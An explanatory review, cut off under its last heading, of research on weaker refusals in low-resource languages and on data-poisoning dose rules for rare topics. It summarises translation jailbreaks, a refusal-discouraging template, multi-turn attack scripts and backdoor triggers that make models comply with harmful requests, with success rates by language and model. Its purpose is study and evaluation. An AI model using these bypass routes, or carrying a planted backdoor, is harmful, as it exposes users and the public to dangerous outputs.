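# Rare Languages, Dialects and Topics as Weak Points in AI Safety Training and Data Poisoning

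## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly copied from the web, and then train it further to act as an assistant that declines dangerous requests. English fills a large part of the collection, while Yoruba, Tajik, a regional dialect or an obscure branch of medicine each fill a very small part. The claim combines two worries that recur in AI safety research about these thinly covered parts of the data. One is that the training that teaches a model to refuse works worst there. The other is that an attacker who wants to corrupt the model by planting bad documents needs the fewest of them there.

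### How a model gets its languages and its refusals

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model reads a vast amount of raw, unlabeled, low-quality internet text and adjusts its parameters to better predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model has learned languages and facts, but also tendencies its developer may not want.

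Fine-tuning comes next, on far less data of far higher quality. The model first learns to imitate a set of good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. So a language can be scarce in the web text, which anyone with a website helps to write, and separately in the fine-tuning examples, which the developer commissions or collects.

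Web text has a long tail of languages, topics and styles that each make up a very small part of it. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. Thousands of other languages share the rest. Topics follow the same pattern. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that web corpora follow steep power laws, in which a few items appear very often and most appear very rarely.

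There is a simple formal picture of this, which Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, take over from earlier theory. Treat the data as a weighted mixture of groups:

D = γ₁D₁ + γ₂D₂ + … + γₖDₖ

Each D on the right is one group, such as texts in Khmer, and its weight γ is the group's share of the whole. The weights sum to 1, and the long tail is the large set of groups with tiny weights. In a corpus of N documents, a group with weight γ has about m = γN documents. Some groups have only one document, and a learner can do well on those groups only by memorising it. This raises a concern about poisoning, because a model that relies on very few documents for a subject may change its answers when someone adds a few more.

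### Several things that "rare" can mean

A thin region is a part of the training distribution with few clean examples. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to measure a proxy instead of counting those examples.

For languages, the usual substitute is their share of web text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sorts 23 languages into resource tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets are derived. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium, and those below 0.1% are low. The low tier includes Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) instead uses the size of each language's section of mC4,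 a multilingual text collection. It places Hindi in the higher-resource group, whereas Aziz and colleagues place it in the middle tier. Neither measure shows how much Hindi any particular model was trained on after its developer filtered and reweighted the text.

A small share of a corpus can also be a large amount of text. One ten-thousandth of a trillion tokens is a hundred million tokens. Work on factual knowledge therefore tends to count documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts the pretraining documents that mention the entities in both a question and its answer. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts names and aliases in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's public training data. When the training corpus is not public, researchers have to rely on word counts from the wider web. *PoisonForge*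 (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, uses such estimates for the subjects it targets, with about 147 million occurrences of "birds" and 7 million of "Guatemala". "Guatemala" is the rarer of the two, but it is not nearly as rare as a language with a few thousand web pages.

Rarity in the safety-training set is separate from rarity in the pretraining data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), lists uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of native-language preference data as two distinct causes of weak safety. A language may have billions of words online but no refusals in the fine-tuning data, and a developer could write a thousand refusals in a language with very little text online.

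Public fame is the loosest proxy for rarity. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which tests what models know, ranks entities by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about each. Speaker counts are a similar proxy for languages, but they are misleading. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists speaker counts alongside a standard scale of language resources from 0 (least) to 5. Yoruba has 47 million speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3. Tajik has roughly eight times as many speakers as Bashkir, but both are in class 1.

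Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no agreed definition. Some papers meant a lack of text, and others a lack of labelled examples, software, linguists or speakers. Elsewhere in the literature, they found the term applied to tasks and subject areas with little labelled data, and even to large languages whose data researchers had deliberately reduced. When two studies of "low-resource" safety disagree, the first question is whether they measured the same thing.

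### Refusals, attacks and poison

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Researchers need to measure it on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones and call the difference selectivity. The refusal gap is how much the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from well-covered languages to thinly covered ones.

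Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For harmful requests, that means the share it answers harmfully. Nawal and colleagues show why this can't be calculated as 100% minus the refusal rate in languages a model handles badly. A harmless reply may be a real refusal, an apology for not knowing the language well enough, or text too garbled to help anyone. All three are scored as safe in a study that counts harmful answers, but not necessarily in one that counts refusals. Another language model usually does the scoring. Nawal and colleagues had native speakers check the scores in English, Chinese and Hindi, but relied on machine translation and other models as judges for their lower-resource languages, so the scores are least certain in the languages that matter most to the claim.

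Data poisoning means placing corrupted examples in pretraining or fine-tuning data to change what the trained model does. One form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger. Careful experimenters therefore report both the model's behaviour without the trigger and the attack success rate with it. They often also report its behaviour with a near-copy of the trigger.

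Untriggered poisoning has no such signal. It changes the answers to ordinary questions on a subject, whoever asks them. Gupta and colleagues study subpopulation poisoning, a version in which the attacker targets a group of inputs without knowing exactly which ones will come up, and tries to leave the model's other answers unchanged.

The poison dose is the number of corrupted examples that must reach the training set to produce a stated effect. The attacker has to write more than that. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the number of attempts at about n/p, where n is the number of poisoned documents needed and p is the probability that a planted text survives collection and filtering. A region with an ordinary dose could therefore be easy to attack if p is high there, or hard to attack if p is low.

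### Three claims in one

With these terms the claim splits into parts that can be true or false separately:

1. Refusal of harmful requests falls as coverage falls.
2. The poison dose falls as the amount of clean data on the target falls.
3. The same regions are weak in both ways.

The basic test of part 1 is to give the same model the same requests in many languages. Researchers have done this often and found a gap between languages. It is harder to establish whether coverage causes the gap, because languages with little text also differ from English in script and ancestry, in how accurately requests can be translated, and in how many refusals the fine-tuning data contains. The best evidence would come from models that differ only in how much text in one language they were trained on. A simple link between coverage and refusals would be less likely if refusals stayed high in a thinly covered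 language or fell sharply in a well-covered one.

Testing part 2 requires an experiment that varies the clean data on the target while keeping the attack and the intended effect fixed. Comparing a popular subject with an obscure one gives weaker evidence because the two may differ in many other ways.

Testing part 3 would require taking both measurements on the same models and the same regions. Findings from the two literatures can't simply be combined, because "rare" means something different in each. A language with millions of clean web pages but no refusals in the fine-tuning data could show a large refusal gap and still be hard to poison. A niche subject in English could be easy to poison, because there are few clean documents to outweigh, yet get the full benefit of English safety training. A model with a poor grasp of a language may also be slow to learn anything in it, including poisoned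 behavior.

### Three rules for the poison dose

Let N be the number of clean examples in the whole corpus and m the number in the target region. There are three competing hypotheses about how the dose depends on N and m.

The oldest hypothesis is that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, so the amount of poison needed is proportional to the corpus size, N. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls, for example, 0.1% of the corpus. Clean text is thought to dilute the poison, so twice as much clean text should take twice as much poison to overcome.

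Under the second rule, the dose is roughly constant whatever N is. Souly and colleagues report a near-constant count for backdoors. They point out that larger models train on more clean data but also need fewer examples to learn, so the two effects could offset each other.

Under the third rule, the dose is proportional to m because poison competes only with clean examples of the same thing. *Nightshade* (2023), which studies image generators, calls the underlying condition "concept sparsity". The training set is huge, but only a small part of it concerns any one concept, and the attacker has to offset only that part and the clean data on related concepts. Gupta and colleagues give the simplest version of the argument. If a learner assigns each group the label that most of its examples carry, flipping more than half of those labels changes the learner's answer for the entire group. This assumes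 that the learner judges each group only by its own examples. If a language model carries knowledge over from English to Khmer, the assumption fails, and clean English text might protect the Khmer answers.

A hypothetical corpus of one billion documents shows how much the rules differ. Half of the documents are in English, and 100,000 are in a small language. In this example, the percentage rule requires 0.1% of N, the constant rule requires 250 documents, and the local rule requires 1% of m.

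| Rule | Dose for the small language | Dose for English | If N doubles and m stays the same | If m doubles and N stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to N | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | doubles | no change |
| Constant | 250 | 250 | no change | no change |
| Proportional to m | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | no change | doubles |

Under the percentage rule, the small language is no easier to attack than English, and the attacker would have to plant ten times as much text as the language has. Under the constant rule, both languages take little planted text to attack, and the attacker has no reason to prefer the small one. Only the third rule supports part 2 of the claim, and it cannot hold for very small m. It predicts that the dose falls towards zero as m does, but a model cannot learn a planted behaviour from no examples. At some point the dose must stop shrinking and become roughly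 constant, as in the second rule.

The rules also conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. If n is fixed, this is the percentage rule. But n depends on the input. If m of the N examples are in a given language and the learner needs r of them, it must draw about rN/m examples from the whole corpus to see that many. Substituting rN/m for n changes the limit from N/n to m/r, which is proportional to the amount of data in that language and does not depend on the size of the corpus. This is only an analogy for language models, because Wang and colleagues prove their conjecture only for some simple classification problems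 and assume an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can delete examples as well as add them.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that extra clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, which all three rules exclude.

The last two columns of the table matter most for interpreting the experiments. Adding unrelated clean text separates the percentage rule from the other two, but distinguishing a constant dose from one proportional to m requires changing m. This is hard to do with backdoors, because the region under attack is the set of inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a string that nobody uses, m is close to zero in both English and Khmer, so the dose would be constant under both the second and third rules.

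## How well refusals carry over to low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) provided early evidence that refusals weaken in low-resource languages. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and labelled each reply by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear.

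Later papers usually quote one result: a 79% success rate in low-resource languages, against less than 1% in English. No single language came near 79%. Yong and colleagues counted a request as successful if GPT-4 answered it harmfully in at least one of four low-resource languages, which is a sensible measure for an attacker who can keep trying. By the same best-of-four measure, the high-resource languages reached 11% and the middle group 22%. The results for single languages look different:

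| Language | Resource group | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | middle | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | middle | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | high | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | high | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
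| English | – | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate is 35% across the four low-resource languages and 3% across the four high-resource ones. The rate for Guarani alone is 16%, which is more relevant than the average to someone who speaks only Guarani.

The results in the Hmong row depend heavily on the choice of measure. GPT-4 refused hardly any requests in Hmong, yet it gave harmful answers to fewer than a third of them. Most of its replies were unclear, usually because it named the language, translated the request into English, misread it or produced nonsense. If unclear replies are left out, 86% of the Hmong answers were harmful, compared with 76% of the Zulu ones, which makes Hmong the weaker language of the two. Yong and colleagues could not explain why the refusals failed, because OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

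At about the same time, Yue Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, which became the usual benchmark for this problem. It has 315 English prompts in 18 categories of harm, each translated into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues found prompts in low-resource languages about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content, even when nobody was trying to trick the model.

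### Plain translation on later models

Translation alone works much less well on the commercial models that researchers have tested since. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) gave six models the AdvBench instructions in ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 0.8% of them harmfully in Bengali and none in Swahili. GPT-4's Bengali figure in 2023 was 13.3% on the same 520 instructions, although the two teams graded the answers differently. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a harder set, GPT-4o's rate was between 3% and 8% in every language. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was between 1.5% and 6%, with English and Swahili tied for the highest.

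Their ten languages included none of the four in which GPT-4 had done worst. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested one of those four, Zulu, along with Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans, on seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the translated requests, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language affected how often a model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies, but it did not predict harmful ones to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.089).

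This is good evidence that these models no longer have a gap as large as the one in 2023, but weak evidence against a smaller one. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the best-translated prompts, and the remaining 47 were too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. English also had the lowest rate of harmful answers on all seven models, which would be surprising if language made no difference.

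Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, still give harmful answers much more often in some languages than in English. Atil and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6% of HarmBench requests in English and 54% in Bengali. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B went from 2% in English to 39.5% in Swahili. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was not much better, at 13.5% in English and 49.5% in Telugu.

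Across models and languages, harmful answers were more common where the model's general accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Some of that correlation probably reflects differences between models rather than between languages, since GPT-4o is both more accurate and safer than an 8-billion-parameter Llama in almost any language.

The gap in refusals between languages also depends only loosely on how much text each language has. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of harmful requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has more web text than Bengali. The requests came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of the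 harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, about two to four times the English rate.

### A formula for separating the causes

A model may give a harmful answer in Swahili because it is unsafe in general, because it is weak in Swahili, or because translation altered that particular request in an odd way. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They ran MultiJail on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the companies' smaller or faster models. They tested most of the models at four settings of the controls for output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, for about 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded.

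Their method, item response theory, comes from exam marking, where it estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are the model configurations and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L is:

P(safe) = σ( α(i) × [ θ(j) + δ(j,L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The other terms are:

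- θ(j), the model's general robustness, whatever the language.
- δ(j,L), how much better or worse that model does in language L than in English.
- β(i), how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ(L), how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- τ(i,L), the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, after everything else. Zhang and colleagues call it the cross-lingual safety gap.
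- α(i), how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so for a hypothetical model with a robustness of 1 and a prompt with a hardness of 0 and an α of 2, the formula gives σ(2), or an 88% chance of a safe answer. In a language with a γ of 0.5, the chance falls to 73%. If the prompt also has a τ of 0.5 in that language, the chance falls to 50%.

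The data can't determine all of these terms without further assumptions, because raising γ for Swahili by 0.3 and lowering every Swahili τ by 0.3 would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore held τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that keeps τ small unless the data clearly support a larger value.

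There is a similar ambiguity between γ and δ, because the results look the same whether every model is slightly weaker in a language or the language is slightly harder. So γ does not isolate the effect of scarce training text, since it would also include the effect of a shortage of Swahili refusals shared across the companies' fine-tuning data.

### Models that fail most in English

English had the most harmful answers in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, giving the most harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese.

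The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of the same model behave similarly. When Zhang and colleagues used only one configuration per model, English was worst for 6 of the 16 models. Most of the effect comes from Grok, whose rate of harmful answers was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek also showed the reversal, but its overall rate was only about 3%, so the differences between languages were much smaller.

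Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it understood less. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find replies in which Grok had failed to understand the language, which made up 2.2% of cases overall and about 4% of the Javanese ones. With those replies removed, the rates of unsafe replies were 22.3% in English and 16.1% in Javanese. The team also read 300 pairs of answers by hand and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

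The check rules out plain failures to understand, but not partial understanding, because its instructions counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine. If a model refused a harmful Javanese request only because it recognised one alarming word, the refusal would still count, although the model might also refuse a harmless sentence containing that word. Testing for this would require matched harmless prompts like those in XSTest, but in Javanese, and MultiJail has none.

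Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a separate benchmark translated with Google Translate. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. The recurrence makes it unlikely that the reversal is a quirk of MultiJail. However, whether a given model is weakest in English can depend on which requests the tester chooses.

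Low-resource languages still had more prompts that were harder to handle safely than the language's general difficulty would predict. These made up 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be largest for prompts about theft, weapons and other physical harms, and smaller for prompts about discrimination. A model can therefore be safer in Javanese on average and still answer some requests in Javanese that it refuses in English.

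### Seventy-nine languages

Only three of MultiJail's languages are low-resource, and none of them is among the world's least covered languages. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) included languages with far less coverage, testing ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had answered safely in English, Migone measured how often it answered the translation unsafely. The mean of this bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst.

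These numbers measure something different from the Stanford results, which is why the two can look incompatible. A model that answers unsafely at random, one time in five, in every language has no language gap. Yet among the requests it answered safely in English, it would still answer a fifth unsafely in Khmer, for a bypass rate of 20%. The comparison includes only requests the model answered safely in English, so it can't show a model doing worse in English, as Grok did. The bypass rate helps estimate what an attacker could gain by translating a refused request, but not how much less safe the model is in the other language.

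The plain difference in unsafe answers is smaller. Welo Data (2026), a company that sells multilingual AI testing, announced Migone as the presenter of its research on this subject. Its earlier article, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), appears to describe the same evaluation, also with ten models and 78 low-resource languages. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English for the most affected models and by 6 to 9 points for others. A third group changed by less than 6 points because its models were already unsafe in English. The company has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but the wide variation between models fits what the academic studies found.

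Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. For example, if 25% of answers in the Indo-European group were unsafe, 35% to 39% would be unsafe in the other two families. Welo Data attributes the difference to how much data each family has, but reports no direct measure of that amount.

Migone's later analysis gives a reason to doubt that explanation. The ranking of language families was similar across models, but it was confounded with broken translations. Machine translation is also trained on text in the target language, so it tends to be worst in languages with the least text. Broken requests could therefore produce the same ranking in every model without any difference in safety training. However, differences between models in the pattern remained after all of Migone's controls.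 Broken translations can't easily explain those differences, because every model received the same ones.

Migone also found that the bypass rates don't rank the models reliably. Researchers can condition the rates on a safe English answer in several reasonable ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three of these methods on the same responses. A developer could therefore choose a method that ranks its model above a competitor's and truthfully advertise the result.

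### Why the same model gets different scores

Atil and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 54% of HarmBench requests harmfully in Bengali and 45% in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also tested the model on HarmBench requests but found a rate of 10.7% in both languages. None of its 75 requests in English drew an unsafe answer, compared with 35 of 375 across five other languages. Both studies found a gap between English and the other languages, but the gap Atil and colleagues found was about four times as large. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, found that a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. The Olmo model's rate on HarmBench, however, rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation.

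The choice of requests explains some of this. Atil and colleagues used HarmBench's 200 standard requests, whereas the smaller test mixed standard requests with ones that come with a supporting passage. The smaller test also left out the copyright requests because they turned out to measure capability rather than safety. Even studies with identical requests can differ in translation, grading, number of answers sampled and treatment of useless replies.

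A bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the request becomes gibberish, the model can't carry it out. If it becomes harmless, the model will probably answer it, and a grader may still mark the answer as harmful. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts for Zhang and colleagues and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. In one Bengali prompt, a request about stealing a car had become a question about warming it up. Graders still marked more than half of the models' answers as unsafe, and the prompt had one of the largest safety gaps in the dataset.

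Errors like this explain some of the most extreme cases but not the general pattern, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 prompts with flawless translations and extreme gaps either involved an idea foreign to the culture or had lost their threatening tone.

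Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. They had native speakers correct the machine-translated prompts and then carry on the conversation themselves, and harmful answers rose by about 12 points in both Xhosa and Zulu. Their conclusion is doubtful because people also beat the automated method by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. People could adapt to what the model said, which would explain the rise in all three languages.

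**Automated judges.** For a fairly safe model, changing the judge can shift the measured rate of harmful answers as much as changing the language does. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same responses. Agreement among three automated judges was lowest in Javanese, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 in English. Two team members checked 300 of GPT-5.2's grades and agreed with more than 93% of them, but they checked only 30 answers per language and relied on Google Translate for Swahili and Javanese.

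A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Zhang and colleagues found more of these borderline prompts in low-resource languages than in English, so a single answer is less reliable there. In their simulation, models differed in only one trait, general safety. The main pattern in the results captured 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. Yong and colleagues and Atil and colleagues each took one answer at the least random setting, which makes a test repeatable but doesn't show how close the model came to answering differently.

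Some studies discard replies that are neither harmful nor refusals, while others count them as a separate category. Atil and colleagues exclude them from their unsafe rates and acknowledge that this could distort the findings where such replies are common. Such replies are common in some low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested four small open models on prompts in African languages, including Twi, a language of Ghana. All four produced much worse output outside English, and Qwen 2.5 often switched to another language. AfriqueQwen, a Qwen variant built for African languages, complied with harmful requests most noticeably in English.

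Refusal counts don't reliably measure safety. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that for prompts that mix languages, fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Lemofouet and colleagues review tests on 12 Indic languages in which requiring a fixed output format raised the number of refusals without preventing successful attacks.

A model can also fail through sycophancy, which means agreeing too readily with its user, for instance by accepting a dangerous assumption in a medical question. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing multilingual benchmarks miss this because they treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying. For someone asking for advice in their own language, sycophancy may matter more than whether the model resists an attacker with a translation tool.

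### When the attacker does more than translate

Most of the attack success rates above come from harmful requests put to the model directly, in a single message. Atil and colleagues also tried two known attacks. One rewrites the request as a statement in formal logic, and the other wraps it in a template designed to discourage refusals. The template had a very uneven effect across languages, as these percentages of harmful answers to HarmBench requests show:

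| Model and request | English | Chinese | Turkish | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, plain | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, template | 15.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 82.0 | 38.5 |
| Sonnet 4, plain | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4, template | 0.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 6.0 | 15.0 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
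| Llama-3.1-8B, template | 94.5 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 72.5 | 60.0 |

On plain requests, the two commercial models look almost equally safe in every language. The template produces large differences between languages, but these don't correspond to coverage. Sonnet 4 resisted it completely in English and failed nearly as often in Chinese as in Swahili, while GPT-4o did better in Turkish than in English. The results suggest that, for these two models, resistance to a particular attack in English may not carry over to other languages, even one with as much text as Chinese.

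The template reversed the order of the languages for Llama. English was its safest language for plain requests but close to its least safe under the template. Averaged over the six models, Telugu was the third least safe language for plain requests and the safest under both attacks. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the same two kinds of attack in ten languages as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable. If they mean the study described here, its results support that claim only for plain requests.

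Long conversations had a similar effect in Marx and Dunaiski's study, which used scripts that approach a harmful goal over several messages, taken from attacks that had already worked in English. The attacks' average success rate across the seven models was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, so their share of it can't explain the difference between them.

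Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at following a complicated trick in a language they know well. Following a logical formula or a ten-message conversation takes much more understanding than answering a plain request. The Zulu and Xhosa conversations fit this explanation, since the models produced more gibberish and irrelevant replies in those two languages than in the others.

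## What goes wrong inside the model

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Zulu knows enough Zulu to answer but has not learned to refuse as reliably in that language. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining covers so much more than safety training that a model acquires abilities no refusal example covers, and it answers harmful requests that rely on them. Yong and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-4, whose harmful answers in low-resource languages were often coherent and on topic.

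The idea implies that the risk should be greatest in languages that the model handles fairly well but has rarely refused requests in. These need not be the least covered languages, since a model that can't process Zulu can't help anyone in Zulu. Wei and colleagues also warned that larger models could make the problem worse if developers did not extend safety training to match the models' wider abilities.

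Mismatched generalization describes a gap between two sets of training data, but it doesn't specify which step fails inside the model. The model may not detect that the Zulu request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and still not refuse. The first failure probably calls for more Zulu text, while the second may only require training the model to refuse requests it already detects as harmful.

### When the model does not understand

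A third possibility is that the model doesn't understand the request. Nawal and colleagues found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals they were given in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. They also audited 200 of these models' Chinese and Hindi answers that graders had marked as not harmful. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In larger and commercial models, real refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% in every language.

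Most studies of models' internals use open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which may well understand the prompts poorly. These studies also usually count refusals rather than harmful answers, so some of the difference they find in refusal rates comes from garbled replies that would be useless to an attacker.

### The harmfulness direction

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result points from the harmless group towards the harmful group:

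v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H is the average for harmful prompts, μ_N is the average for harmless ones, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. This v is the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness score of a new prompt x, with activations h(x), is its projection onto that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

As an invented example, if each prompt had two activations instead of thousands, and the two averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1), their difference would be (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (5, 5) would then score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

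Researchers use the name "refusal direction" for two different quantities. Some use it for v, because adding v to the activations makes a model refuse. Others use it for the average difference between prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered.

Aziz and colleagues calculated v from ten high-resource languages together, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. They chose the layer where the direction had the most influence on refusals and then applied the same v to all 23 of their languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, which Google Translate had produced from the same English originals. The three models refused these percentages of the harmful prompts:

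| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so on average they still treated harmful and harmless prompts differently. In some languages, though, the two refusal rates were nearly the same. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba.

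The choice of automated judge affects measured refusal rates less for low-resource languages than for some better-covered ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 57.0% in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, but both rates were about 40 points higher with a second judge. Switching to a third judge changed each model's average by less than 4 points across the four low-resource languages that judge could handle.

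### How a model can separate harm without refusing it

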